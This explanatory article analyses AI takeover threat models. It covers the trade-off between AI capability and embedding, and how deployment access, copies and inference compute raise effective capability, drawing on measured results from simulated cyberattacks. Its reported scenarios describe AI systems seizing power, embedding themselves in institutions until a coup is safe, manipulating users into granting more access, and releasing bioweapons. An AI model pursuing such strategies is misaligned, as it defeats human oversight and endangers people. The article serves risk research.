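# How deployment access amplifies an AI system's effective capability

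## What are capability and embedding, and why are they traded against each other?

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence systems seize power from humanity and people cannot take it back. Researchers disagree about whether one could happen. Those who think it is possible usually describe one of two situations. In some accounts, a single system is so much more capable than any person that it could win with no money, no weapons and perhaps only an internet connection. In others, the systems are roughly as able as skilled humans, but they already run much of the economy and the armed forces when a conflict begins, which leaves people little to fight with.

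These accounts differ in two quantities. *Capability* is what an AI system can do, such as writing software, planning, persuading people, or designing a drug or a weapon. *Embedding* is how much economic, governmental or military work AI systems run, and how hard it would be for people to take that work back. A bank could tomorrow drop an AI system that drafts its letters, but it could not drop the AI systems that handle all its payments and lending if its experienced staff left years ago. Arguments about takeover often treat capability and embedding as substitutes, on the reasoning that the more work AI systems already run, the less capable they would have to be to overpower human opposition, and that a capable enough system would not need to be running any.

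### What an AI system consists of

A *model* is the trained program at the centre of a modern AI system. Its *weights* are the billions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), the weights start out random. An automated process then gives the model an example, checks the answer, and adjusts each weight slightly according to whether it made the right answer more or less probable. After billions of repetitions, the outputs become useful. The finished weights are stored as a file, which is easy to copy.

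Language models read and write text in *tokens*, pieces about the length of a short word, and processing each token takes some arithmetic. *Training compute* is the computing power developers use to set the model's weights. *Inference compute* is the computing power used to run the model afterwards, and it grows with the number of tokens and the number of copies. Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025) estimate in *AI 2027*, a forecast written as a story, that training OpenAI's GPT-4 took 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, compared with 3 × 10²³ for the earlier GPT-3. An *agent* is a model that other software connects to tools, such as a web browser or a company's code, so that it can carry out tasks with many steps under little supervision.

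### A case at each end, and one between

Holden Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) presents both arguments. The first, which Karnofsky takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, concerns a superintelligence, a system vastly more intelligent than any human. It could break into software across the world, manipulate people, get rich quickly and invent weapons that are cheap to build and too strong for any army. The other argument assumes only systems about as capable as humans, provided there are enough of them (Karnofsky estimates hundreds of millions of copies) and they gather resources to match.

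Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute defend the argument from capability in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. An entry in its online supplement, *How will AIs be able to affect us if they’re digital?*, considers a system with little more than an internet connection. It could pay people for help, blackmail them, trick them or simply ask, much as crime bosses have run their empires from prison. It could also do whatever a remote worker or a hacker can do from a computer. They think a superintelligence might not need robots, because a couple of assistants with access to a biology laboratory could be enough. Another entry, *Wouldn’t AI need to grow into a whole civilization before it could be dangerous?*, adds that the system could use existing DNA synthesis laboratories to make its own biotechnology, and existing robots to build better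 robot factories, until it could support itself.

The evidence for this is mostly analogy. AI Frontiers repeats the book's comparison with Stockfish, a chess program whose victory over a human is predictable even though its moves are not. The comparison is limited because chess players start with equal pieces, whereas the dispute about takeover is over how large a material disadvantage superior skill can overcome. According to a review of the book in Lawfare, Yudkowsky and Soares leave three questions open, including whether a misaligned AI, one with goals that people did not intend, would succeed in overthrowing humanity.

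In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback, describes the opposite case, in which companies, police forces and militaries have handed more and more work to AI systems because the systems do it well. Some of those systems seek influence, but for a long time the best way to get it is to be useful and look harmless. Eventually society passes the point where it could recover if many of them failed together. Then a war or a serious cyberattack sets off a few failures, and those set off others. Christiano also sketches a version with no visible catastrophe, in which military leaders issue an order, nothing happens, and their attempt to respond runs into the same problem. The systems in this story need less capability than one that must start with no access and win over a laboratory assistant, but they still need enough to outwit whatever people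 or programs check on them.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humans could lose influence without a coordinated bid for power or a sudden jump in capability. On its account, economies and states serve people largely because they depend on people. About 60% of US GDP goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. If AI systems do the work instead, wages shrink and households can buy less. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has little incentive to represent its citizens. Firms that insist on close human oversight lose ground to firms that do not.

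Whether gradual disempowerment counts as takeover depends partly on how the word is defined. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, reserves the term for AI systems that actively seize power. Here, gradual disempowerment marks the far end of the range, where the ability to fight humans no longer matters. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they still assume uninterrupted progress in AI while humans slowly lose power.

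The darker of the two endings of *AI 2027* falls in between. In late 2027 a fictional company is running 400,000 copies of Agent-5, a system far better than the best humans at AI research. Agent-5 could plausibly attempt a coup at that point, but people could probably still “pull the plug”, so it first makes itself indispensable, embedding itself in institutions until a coup is safe to attempt. Members of Congress, cabinet officials and generals come to rely on its advice. During 2028 the US military uses it for weapons work because it fears China, and by the end of the year AI-directed factories are making a million robots a month. The killing starts only in 2030, when a successor system releases biological weapons after the AIs have captured government and the media.

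### How published scenarios differ

Most proposals fall within this range. The table lists seven that recur in discussions of AI risk, roughly in order of how much the AI systems would need to be able to do at the moment of takeover.

| Scenario | Proposed by | What the AI systems must be able to do | What they already run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain in a box | Bostrom, Yudkowsky | Defeat every opponent from almost no starting resources | Next to nothing |
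| Soft takeoff to decisive advantage | Daniel Kokotajlo | Defeat humanity and rival AI systems | The assets of one leading project, in an economy full of AI |
| Flash economy | Andrew Critch | Build their own infrastructure at great speed, then defend it | Whole industries, within about two years of a sudden advance |
| Another (outer) alignment failure story | Christiano | Seize the sensors and records that people check, by force if need be | Factories, drones and money across the economy |
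| Production Web | Critch | Keep production going against human attempts to stop it | Chains of automated companies |
| Going out with a bang | Christiano | Strike during a crisis and keep humans from regaining control | Companies, policing, manufacturing |
| Going out with a whimper | Christiano | Nothing, since they make no overt attempt | A growing share of society's decisions |

The last two rows are the two halves of *What failure looks like*. A system usually needs less capability the more it already holds, but the leading project in Kokotajlo's scenario starts with a lot and still needs enormous capability, because it has to beat other advanced AI systems as well as people. The kind of ability needed also changes, which a single number for "capability" leaves out. A system that begins with nothing needs to be good at taking over other people's infrastructure, mainly through persuasion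 and hacking, while one that already operates factories and drones needs to be good at using them against resistance.

Researchers' views are spread across this range. In a 2021 survey, Alexis Carlier, Sam Clarke and Jonas Schuett asked leading people in AI safety and governance to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to estimate how likely each scenario was to be the cause. On average, respondents assigned 16% to a brain-in-a-box superintelligence, 16% to Christiano's bang, 18% to the whimper, and the rest to war, misuse and other causes. Opinions may well have changed since.

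### The trade-off curve

On a graph with capability on the vertical axis and embedding on the horizontal, each point represents a possible state of the world, defined by how capable AI systems are and how much people have handed over to them. The *trade-off curve* joins the points at which AI systems would have just enough of both to overpower human opposition. It starts high on the left, with a superintelligence that has only an internet connection, and slopes down to the right, nearing the bottom where people have handed over almost everything. AI systems could take over at any point above and to the right of the curve, while humans would win a fight at any point below and to the left of it.

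In symbols, let C stand for capability, E for embedding and R for the strength of human opposition, and let F(C, E) be the strength that AI systems could bring to a conflict, which rises with both C and E. The curve is then the set of points where

F(C, E) = R.

The curve's steepness at any point shows how much less capability AI systems would need if they had one more unit of embedding. Better human defences raise R and move the curve up and to the right. A war or natural disaster lowers R and moves it down and to the left. Christiano expects the break to come during such an event.

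A world beyond the curve will not necessarily suffer a takeover, since the AI systems might never attempt one. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction. It describes a “state of vulnerability”, in which AI systems have, or could obtain on their own, enough capability, resources and permissions to cause a loss of control. Misaligned goals or a malfunction would still have to trigger the loss of control.

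Nobody has measured this curve. It is an aid to thinking, and neither of its axes has an agreed unit. Stix and colleagues set no thresholds for the capabilities that would lead to loss of control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) writes down a related quantity, a gap

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t),

between the consequential capabilities of AI systems at time t and the combined capacity of developers, governments and institutions to monitor, constrain and interrupt them. The paper offers the formula as a schematic and derives no universal safety threshold from it. It does support the downward slope in words: more limited systems can create difficult control problems when people deploy them at sufficient scale.

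Even the rough height of the curve is disputed. Economic reasoning suggests that a project must command a substantial share of the world's output or computing power before it can beat everyone else, but history suggests that far less can be enough. In 1920 Hitler had a tiny share of the world's resources, and twenty years later he controlled much of Europe. This example is weaker evidence for the capability end of the curve than it seems, because much of his rise consisted of embedding, as he acquired a party, a state and an army.

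### The independence assumption

People who use a curve like this usually assume that a system can move along one axis without moving along the other. They can then hold capability at the level of a skilled human and ask how widely businesses and armies can adopt the system before the world crosses the curve. If adoption itself lets the system do more, the world moves up as it moves right, and it crosses the curve sooner than adoption alone would suggest.

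Deployment can give an AI system five things, each of which might raise its effective capability. Effective capability is what the same model can do with everything a deployment gives it.

- **Computing power.** With more inference compute a model can work through more steps and try more answers before it settles on one.
- **Copies.** A company that serves more customers runs more instances of its model (perhaps 200,000 at a time for OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025, by Yudkowsky and Soares's rough estimate), and many instances can share out work that would take one too long.
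- **Money.** A system that earns money can buy or rent hardware and so, as Karnofsky notes, run more copies, and it can also pay people to do what it cannot.
- **Data.** A system inside an organisation can read what outsiders never see, as Agent-5 in *AI 2027* draws on company emails and chat messages to outplay everyone at office politics.
- **Feedback.** A system in use generates a record of which attempts worked, and it or its developers can improve on the next attempt by trial and error.

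Greater capability may also lead to deeper embedding. Stix and colleagues expect firms and governments to give better systems more critical work and wider permissions because they benefit from doing so. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that once AIs are smart enough to take over with a million instances, a million instances will soon be running. They therefore put little weight on which route comes first. In *What if AI is developed only slowly, and it slowly integrates with society?* they predict only the endpoint, and expect power to pass to AI systems on the slow path as well.

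Bales describes two loops that could drive such growth. In the technical loop, AI tools help people build better AI tools. In the economic loop, profitable AI attracts research funding, which leads to better systems and more profit. Bales adds that diminishing returns could undermine both loops. If they do, a large rise in embedding would increase capability only slightly, and the two axes could be treated as approximately separate. If instead each round of deployment produces a large gain in capability, and each gain leads to more deployment, then no system stays at one point on the graph for long.

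## Can an AI system's capability be separated from what it has access to?

Some definitions of "capability" would settle this question without any evidence. If a system's capability includes every server and tool it can use, adding a server increases its capability by definition. Access cannot change capability if the term means only what the weights make possible in principle.

Published definitions draw the line between capability and access in different places. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) includes a capacity for tool use in capability, but treats capability as a potential whose consequences depend on the organisations and markets around it. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), a framework for governing AI agents, instead classes an agent's tools, its memory and the language model itself as "affordances", roughly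 the opportunities that a thing offers for action. It uses "capability" for what these components can do together, such as execute code.

### What "able" takes for granted

Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, propose that a model can do X if it would reliably succeed at X when it "tried". *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites this definition in its guidance for testers. In this technical sense, a model tries to do X when the best explanation of its output is that the model is directed at X, which implies nothing about whether it has a mind. A tester can check this by altering the question. Suppose a model answers 57 to "What is 23 + 34?" If it is adding, the answer should change when the tester replaces 23 with 24, and stay the same when the tester asks for "the sum of 23 and 34". A model instructed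 to always output 57 will answer the original question correctly but fail the check.

Harding and Sharadin take a language model to be the function that receives a list of tokens and scores every token in the vocabulary. They treat everything else as a background condition, including the prompt, the rule for picking the next token from the scores, any output filter and any outside program that runs the model's code. They compare these conditions to the lighting in a room where a man inspects vases for forgeries, because bad light can spoil his performance without removing his skill. They admit that the boundary is largely a convention, and suggest that whatever testers hold fixed across all evaluations of a model can count as part of the model.

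Harding and Sharadin's full definition requires only that *some* set of background conditions exists in which the model reliably succeeds when it tries. It doesn't limit how long the model can run or how many attempts it gets. Most people would say that a model that solves a certain problem once in 10,000 attempts cannot solve it. But given 50,000 attempts and a program that recognises a correct answer, the model will succeed more than 99% of the time, and could well count as able under this definition. The definition therefore counts abilities regardless of the resources they require. Those resources matter a great deal in a dispute about takeover, because a system with no access cannot get them. Harding and Sharadin come close to accounting for them in a footnote, where they suggest that the computing power needed to bring out an ability through light further training could measure how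 hard it is to bring out.

They also define a narrower notion that suits the dispute better. A *deployment-specific* ability is something a model can do under the conditions of a particular deployment. In their example, a chatbot behind a perfect content filter keeps its general ability to write harmful text but lacks that ability in this deployment. A deployment can also add abilities, for instance by connecting the model to a program that runs its code.

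### Absolute, contextual and reachable capability

Auditors face the same problem in practice, since a company may change what a system can use after they have tested it. *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, by Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, uses "affordances" to mean the resources and opportunities in a system's surroundings through which it can influence the world. It then divides capability into three sets. *Absolute* capabilities are everything a system could do given any hypothetical set of affordances. *Contextual* capabilities are what it could do with the affordances it has now. *Reachable* capabilities include the contextual ones and whatever it could do with affordances it could obtain from its present position.

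A chatbot in cold storage has an absolute capability for conversation, but no contextual capability for it until someone loads and runs it. In another example, GPT-4 may be unable to add two six-digit numbers unaided. If it can browse the web, it can find a calculator, so adding them is one of its reachable capabilities.

Sharkey and colleagues describe absolute capability and affordances as "orthogonal", meaning that either can vary without the other. This follows from their definitions. Absolute capability ranges over every hypothetical set of affordances, so no actual affordance could add to it. Putting absolute capability on the vertical axis of the trade-off curve therefore makes the two axes independent by definition. It is also of little use for understanding a conflict, in which AI systems would have to use what they have or can get. Yudkowsky and Soares are making a claim about reachable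 capability when they describe a superintelligence that needs only an internet connection.

If the capability axis measures contextual or reachable capability, it is not independent of how embedded a system is. Sharkey and colleagues count the extent of a system's distribution among its affordances, meaning how many people it interacts with and how far it is integrated into other systems. This is close to a description of embedding. In their scheme, wider deployment directly expands contextual and reachable capability, so they want auditors to examine each decision that expands a system's affordances.

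Their scheme does not clearly separate a system from what it has access to. They count a system's standing instructions and the databases it searches as parts of the system, because these can change what it is able to do. If a developer pastes the manual for some hacking software into the instructions, the system may show offensive skills that the model lacked. If the model reads the same manual on a public website, the manual counts as an affordance instead. The distinction hardly matters to an auditor, who has reason to test again after either change. Measuring how much of a system's ability comes from outside the model requires a stricter rule, and the simplest is to hold the weights fixed and report everything else.

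### Access and permission

Stix and colleagues, who like Sharkey work at Apollo Research, split the outside factors further. *Deployment context* is a system's intended use and the environment it operates in. They keep the notion of affordances and add *permissions*, the system's authorisations to use its capabilities through those affordances. For an agent that checks a bank's accounts for errors, the deployment context is the checking and the bank, and the agent's login to the payments system is an affordance. The bank's rule that the agent may read transactions but not send money is a permission. If the login does let the agent send money, the rule holds only as long as the agent follows it or someone is watching.

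*Access* here means the computing power, money, tools, accounts, data and connections that a system can actually use, and *permission* means what people have authorised it to do with them. Effective capability depends on access, whether or not the system has permission to use it.

Stix and colleagues focus on these outside factors because researchers do not yet understand well which capabilities and tendencies inside a system would contribute to loss of control. A bank, for example, can withhold a login from a system before researchers settle that question. But Stix and colleagues also warn that highly advanced systems might manipulate poorly informed users into granting them more affordances and permissions. If they can, a system's access depends partly on its capability.

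### Capability and power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor prefer to use "capability" for a property of the AI system itself and "power" for the ability to change one's environment. Power therefore depends on both the system and its surroundings, which people control. In *AGI is not a milestone*, they write that people who worry about artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work, often conflate the two. Their *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* concludes that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, and that many limits on its power are external, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, a commentary on their work, traces their main disagreement with people who expect superintelligence to this distinction. Those people tend to assume that a more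 capable model will be more powerful, which Narayanan and Kapoor do not take for granted.

Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, supports the distinction with the example of Stalin. If intelligence meant success at reaching one's goals in many different areas of life, Stalin would count as the most intelligent person in history, yet he owed much of his success to a party, a police force and an army.

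Separating capability from power is useful against anyone who reasons directly from a test score to a takeover, and it draws attention to the many places where people could intervene between the two. But it hides the ways that power can increase capability. For software, some kinds of power do this within minutes. Stalin could hire advisers, but an AI system that gains control of a data centre can also run a thousand copies of itself or think a hundred times as long about the next morning's decision, which Stalin could not do.

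Narayanan and Kapoor also measure people's abilities differently from an AI system's. In the guide, they argue that human intelligence is special because people master tools, including AI. They reject a purely biological measure of human ability, so better AI makes people more able. By the same reasoning, better tools make an AI system more able. People often do decide which tools a system gets, as Narayanan and Kapoor could reply, but that doesn't settle how much the tools add once the system has them.

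Barack and Jaegle (2022), in *Extended Intelligence*, reject the separation. They take intelligence to be a disposition to perform tasks successfully, and argue that an agent will generally not perform equally well if its context changes. They therefore attribute the disposition to the agent and its context together, which they call an "agent-in-context". They are probably right that no one can divide a system's success between its weights and its surroundings. No one can divide a field's area between its length and its width either, but it still makes sense to ask how much larger the field would be if it were ten metres longer. Similarly, a tester can change a model's access while holding the model fixed, or the reverse.

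### A curve in place of a score

Most published test results make that comparison difficult because each gives one score at one budget. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has explored measures that treat ability as a curve. Let s(x) be the score a system reaches when users spend x on it, in dollars, tokens or hours. An ordinary benchmark result is one point on this curve, at a value of x the tester picked.

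The choice of budget can decide which system looks better. Suppose system A scores 60% on any budget of $10 or more, while system B scores 40% on $10 and 80% on $1,000. A tester with $10 per task will rank A first, a tester with $1,000 will rank B first, and both will be right. One score is an adequate summary if the curve of score against budget flattens early, but if the curve is still climbing at the largest budget tested, a reader also needs to know how steeply. Economists would express the steepness as an *elasticity*, the percentage change in one quantity that goes with a 1% change in another. With an elasticity of 0.5, a 1% larger budget raises the score by about 0.5%.

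METR also uses such curves to compare AI with people. Its "expenditure horizon" is the largest budget at which an agent does at least as well as a human with the same budget. The measure fits a pattern METR's researchers describe, in which agents do better on small budgets and humans do better on large ones. If an agent does better at every budget, the horizon has no finite value and is no longer informative.

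Drawing the curve is hard. An agent with a week to work may plan differently from one with a day, so stopping a week-long run after a day doesn't show how the agent would perform if it had only a day. The software around the agent also affects the result. If the agent runs experiments, x should include their cost as well as the cost of running the model.

The curve gives a precise meaning to the separation. *Stand-alone capability* is what a fixed model can do under a stated, modest budget of computing power, tools and time, whereas *effective capability* takes in all the access that a given deployment supplies. If m is the model, a₀ the modest package of access and a the deployment's package, then

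C₀ = s(m, a₀) and C = s(m, a),

where C₀ is stand-alone capability and C is effective capability. The gap between them is what the deployment adds. Here a is a list of resources instead of a sum of money, because some access has no market price. A hospital's patient records are an example, and so is the authority to give orders to a military unit.

Stand-alone capability is a reference point that depends on the choice of a₀, the modest access package. A tester who includes web search in that package will attribute less of the system's capability to deployment than one who leaves it out. This is not a problem as long as the tester reports what the package contained.

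### Three ways capability and deployment depend on each other

Access changes what a model achieves without changing its weights. The gain can appear as soon as the model gets access, and much of it disappears when someone removes that access. Access in this sense includes both Harding and Sharadin's background conditions and Sharkey and colleagues' affordances.

Deployment can also change the next model, because customers' payments fund research and records of what worked can become training data. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Narayanan says that AI systems can learn to handle unusual cases without hand-written code, but that they will often have to learn this inside real organisations doing real tasks. Ajeya Cotra, the other participant, asks whether more capable models might carry over skills from areas where data is easy to collect. If they do, later models will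 depend less on deployment. Harding and Sharadin count a model after further training as a different model, which separates deployment's effect on training from the effect of access. The effect on training also lasts longer, since withdrawing a product does not remove what its use has already contributed to its successor's weights.

Capability also affects how widely a system is deployed, since firms tend to give better systems more work, although adoption may be slow. If a system persuaded its users to give it a login with wider access, its capability would also have increased its deployment, but without a decision by the firm.

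These effects require different evidence. A tester can measure what access adds by running the same model on two different budgets, perhaps in an afternoon. The effect of deployment on the next model takes at least one round of development to appear, and revenue contributes to it only if the company spends the money on research. Suppose a company owns 100,000 chips and its AI system can direct the work of 200. The 100,000 chips are some evidence of how good the company's next model might be, but the present system's effective capability depends on the 200 it can direct.

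A feedback loop needs an effect in each direction. Access can shift the trade-off even if no loop exists, as a static example shows.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, we measure capability and embedding on logarithmic scales, where each additional unit means a tenfold increase. We assume that AI systems could overpower human opposition whenever effective capability plus embedding is at least 10. In the notation of the trade-off curve, F(C, E) = C + E and R = 10. Adding the two assumes that a tenfold gain in either exactly makes up for a tenfold loss in the other.

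If access adds nothing, effective capability equals stand-alone capability, and embedding of 4 requires capability of 6. Now let each unit of embedding bring enough access to add 0.5 to effective capability:

C = C₀ + 0.5E.

The condition for takeover becomes C₀ + 0.5E + E ≥ 10, or

C₀ ≥ 10 − 1.5E.

With an embedding of 4, a model needs a stand-alone capability of only 4. The deployment supplies the other 2 units, a factor of 100 on this scale.

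| Embedding | Stand-alone capability needed if access adds nothing | Stand-alone capability needed if each unit of embedding adds 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 8 | 7 |
| 4 | 6 | 4 |
| 6 | 4 | 1 |

The required *effective* capability is the same in both cases, so a curve with effective capability on the vertical axis does not move. A tester who measures a stand-alone capability of 4 on a modest budget, then reads the result off that curve without accounting for access, will conclude that AI systems of this kind become dangerous at an embedding of 6. In the example, these systems become dangerous at an embedding of 4, which is a hundredth as much.

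The constant 0.5 is the weakest part of the example. It makes each tenfold increase in embedding multiply effective capability by about 3.2, however much access the system already has. In a real deployment, early increases might add a lot to capability and later ones little, and some forms of embedding would give the system almost no usable access. For example, an AI system that approves loans at thousands of bank branches might have no way to run a program of its own.

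### Does this count embedding twice?

Embedding (E) appears twice in the condition C₀ + 0.5E + E ≥ 10 because it stands for two separate advantages. The E term represents control. An AI system that runs a port can stop the cranes or reroute a shipment, and people who want to resist it have to manage without the port. The 0.5E term represents added effective capability. If the system can also use the port's servers to work through its plans, the plans may be better. A system could have either advantage alone. One that operates the cranes with a small, fixed amount of computing power has control but no extra capability, while a research agent on a large rented cluster has extra capability but controls nothing that people depend on.

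However, the objection is right about hardware. A server cannot schedule cranes and compute a plan for seizing power at the same moment, and if the cranes stop, people will notice. Suppose, in the worked example, that everything embedding contributes comes through hardware and that the AI systems split the hardware evenly between the two uses. Halving a quantity subtracts about 0.3 on this scale. Control then contributes 3.7 instead of 4, and access adds 1.85 instead of 2, so the stand-alone capability needed rises from 4 to about 4.45. If the systems could divert only one server in a hundred without attracting attention, control would stay at almost 4, access would add 1, and the stand-alone capability needed would be about 5. Both figures are still below the 6 needed when access adds nothing.

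Money is subject to the same limit, since a dollar spent on the port's fuel cannot also rent a server. But an AI system can use information, such as a password or detailed knowledge of how a ministry handles emergencies, for both its daily work and a hostile plan without using it up.

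## How much does more computing power raise what an AI system can do?

Computing power is the easiest part of a deployment to study, since a tester can vary it while keeping the same model. A model does roughly the same amount of arithmetic for every token it produces, so it mostly uses extra computing power by producing more tokens. It can write out the intermediate steps of a problem and refer back to them, as a person does when multiplying large numbers on paper. It can also drop a failed approach and try another. If it has tools, it can check its work, for instance by running a program it has written and using the error message to fix the mistake.

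A budget of ten million tokens covers far less than ten million tokens of new text, because an agent rereads much of its own history at every step and testers usually count those tokens too. A model can also read only a limited amount at once. When a run exceeds that limit, the software around the model can replace the older part with a summary that the model has written.

### Simulated cyberattacks

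The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* covers attacks by seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on two simulated computer networks. A complete attack takes 32 steps on the simulated company network and seven on the simulated industrial control system. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still improving at the largest budget. The person running the model needed no technical skill to get this improvement.

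The 59% must be a relative gain. With 10 million tokens, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 completed an average of 9.8 of the company network's 32 steps. A gain of 59 percentage points would raise that average to nearly 29, but the best single run reached only 22. If the largest gain, 59%, was Opus 4.6's, its average rose to about 15.6 steps. Ten times as many tokens would then have produced 1.59 times as many completed steps, an elasticity of about 0.2.

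Newer models made a bigger difference than larger token budgets. With a budget of 10 million tokens, GPT-4o, released in August 2024, averaged 1.7 steps, while Opus 4.6, released eighteen months later, averaged 9.8. On the industrial network, even the most recent models in the study averaged only 1.2 to 1.4 of the seven steps.

AISI and the security company Irregular also tried larger token budgets on shorter hacking tasks. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, raising the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens let models solve an additional 8% or so of AISI's tasks. Each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. Runs with the 50-million-token limit cost around $10 on average and never more than $60.

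Models released before November 2025 gained less from the larger budgets. In these tests, the better models also gained more from the same access, whereas the worked example in the previous section assumed that a given amount of access adds the same amount to every model's capability.

### Mathematics, software and medicine

Hacking could be a special case. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 on five sets of hard tasks from other fields. Each model attempted each task ten times, with a limit of 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt, and could submit up to 999 answers. In half the attempts, the model received feedback on whether each answer was right (or, for the medical tasks, a score). In the other half, it received only confirmation that its answer had been saved.

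The table shows the average gain when the researchers went from the largest budget that testers typically use to their own limit.

| Benchmark | Subject | Typical budget (tokens) | Limit in the study (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many fields | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
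| TerminalBench | Computer work by typed commands | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 (points on its own scale) |

The mathematics figure is uncertain, since it comes from only twelve problems and the gain varied widely between models.

*More compute, more capability*, AISI's summary of this work, gives a much higher figure for software, a rise of about 25% between 1 million and 10 million tokens. The two results are compatible. Testers already give software agents large budgets, so most of the improvement happens before the starting points in the table.

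The summary leaves unclear whether the 25% is relative or in percentage points, but it is probably relative, because the other figure in the same sentence almost certainly is. That figure is a gain of about 22% on Humanity's Last Exam between budgets of 1 million and 5 million tokens, whereas McFadyen and colleagues found an average gain of only 11.9 points over the wider range from 64,000 to 5 million. On TerminalBench, where the models averaged about 66% at the largest budget, a relative gain of 25% would mean a rise from about 53%.

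On HealthBench, all six models stopped improving within 16,000 tokens. When a model could submit more than one answer, the share of attempts whose best answer passed a set mark rose by 14 percentage points, and most of that gain came within three submissions. But the models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. The scoring program picked out the best answer, which a doctor using such a system would have to do themselves.

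The effect of feedback was clearest on Humanity's Last Exam. Resubmitting added 25.2 points when the model received feedback on whether its answer was right, and 9.3 points when it did not. Outside an exam, nobody has an answer key for questions like these. Such feedback is more realistic in programming, because a programmer can often write a test that a correct program will pass.

### Longer tasks need more tokens

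AISI also compared how long a task takes a skilled person with the fewest tokens any model had used to solve it, across 211 software tasks and 78 hacking tasks. With h for human time and T for tokens, the relation is roughly

T = k × h^β, with β between 0.7 and 1.0,

where k is a constant. A task that takes a person ten times as long therefore needs five to ten times as many tokens. AISI's rule of thumb is thousands of tokens for a minute of human work, millions for an hour and billions for a week. Those round numbers climb faster than the formula, so they are only a rough guide.

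A tight budget therefore rules out the longest tasks first. In AISI's tests, no model completed the attack on the company network with a budget below 30 million tokens. AISI's estimates of the time a human expert would need for that attack range from 14 to 20 hours.

AISI also measured the best models' *time horizon* on hacking tasks, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. The horizon therefore grew about sevenfold on a budget twenty times larger, an elasticity of about 0.65. If the models had lacked only tokens, the formula implies that the horizon would have grown at least twentyfold. They must also have failed long tasks for other reasons, such as an early mistake they didn't detect.

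### Where the curves flatten

Other analyses put more weight on diminishing returns. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord used a METR chart of performance against cost to calculate what AI agents cost per hour of equivalent human work. For GPT-5, the cost was about $13 an hour on tasks that take a person 45 minutes and $120 an hour, the same as a human engineer, on tasks that take two hours. The cost of one task therefore rose from about $10 to $240, a 24-fold increase for a task less than three times as long. Ord warns that the chart's prices for OpenAI models were estimates and may be several times too high, though a uniform error would not change the ratio.

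Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, asked whether a developer could evade a legal limit on training compute by using more compute for inference. He compared many models on several benchmarks and found that their scores levelled off past a certain number of tokens, regardless of when the models were released. Models with more training compute scored higher at every inference budget.

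He also estimated an exchange rate. A developer who saves a factor of ten in training compute has to spend about 1.4 orders of magnitude more on inference to get the same score. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so this is

10^1.4 ≈ 25

times as much. His example is a set of difficult science questions called GPQA Diamond, on which models trained with about 10²⁵ operations needed 111,300 tokens to score 70%, while models trained with about 10²⁴ needed 1.6 million. Those two numbers actually give a ratio of 14, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude. Both ratios lie within the range of 10 to 100 that Villalobos and Atkinson had estimated earlier. The true cost may be lower, since a model trained with less compute is usually smaller and does less arithmetic per token.

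The saving on training happens once, but the extra inference recurs with every answer. Suppose the larger model uses 10¹⁶ operations per answer, and the smaller one uses 25 times as many. Choosing the smaller model saves 9 × 10²⁴ operations in training and costs an extra 2.4 × 10¹⁷ per answer. The saving runs out after

9 × 10²⁴ ÷ (2.4 × 10¹⁷) ≈ 38 million answers.

A company with a popular chatbot would do better to train the larger model, but someone who already has the smaller model and needs a few thousand very good answers should get more from paying for the inference. An AI system planning a takeover would be more like the second case, because it could not wait for a better model but might be able to run the existing one for longer.

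Bigger jumps soon become impractical. At the same exchange rate, a model would need about 16,000 times the inference compute to match one trained with 1,000 times as much compute. The levelling-off Ruiloba Portilla found suggests it would stop improving long before that.

### Why the studies disagree

Some of the disagreement is only about description, because "no plateau" and "diminishing returns" can both correctly describe the same curve. If each doubling of the budget adds five points, the curve is a straight line on AISI's charts, where each step along the horizontal axis multiplies the budget. But the first five points might take a million tokens and the next five another two million, so the gain per token keeps falling.

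The studies also differed in their methods, tasks and models. AISI gave the same model different budgets. Ruiloba Portilla mostly grouped different models by how many tokens they had used, and a model may have been in the highest group because it was inefficient. Several of his benchmarks consist of questions, which give a model less opportunity to test its answer than a hacking task does. The models Ord studied predate the marked improvement AISI saw in how models use large budgets.

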